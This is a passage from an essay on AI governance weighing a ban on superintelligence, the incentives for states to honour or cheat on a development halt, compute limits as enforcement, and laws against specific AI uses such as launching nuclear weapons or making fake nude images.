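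Superintelligence is the easiest kind of AI to oppose, since nobody would lose a product they own, but it is also the hardest to define. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that it is hard to define in law when a computer has become too much like a human mind, and that a ban might drive the work underground or abroad.

Critics also say that each government would have reason to cheat on a halt even if all would be better off with one. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a halt would be in a state's own interest. For example, a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would gain little by building one before its rivals. The paper finds little room for a moratorium at present, but also signs that this is starting to change.

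Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require something like a compute limit, as MIRI recognises in its draft. People who support the ban because they think they would lose nothing by it might support it less once it meant inspecting data centres and restricting research.

Rules against particular uses of AI meet the most conditions, at least when the use is widely disliked and easy to describe, like letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Such rules can also be useful even if they sometimes fail. For example, a law against fake nude images is still worth having after someone breaks it and harms a victim. However, rules against particular uses don't restrict the training of AI models.
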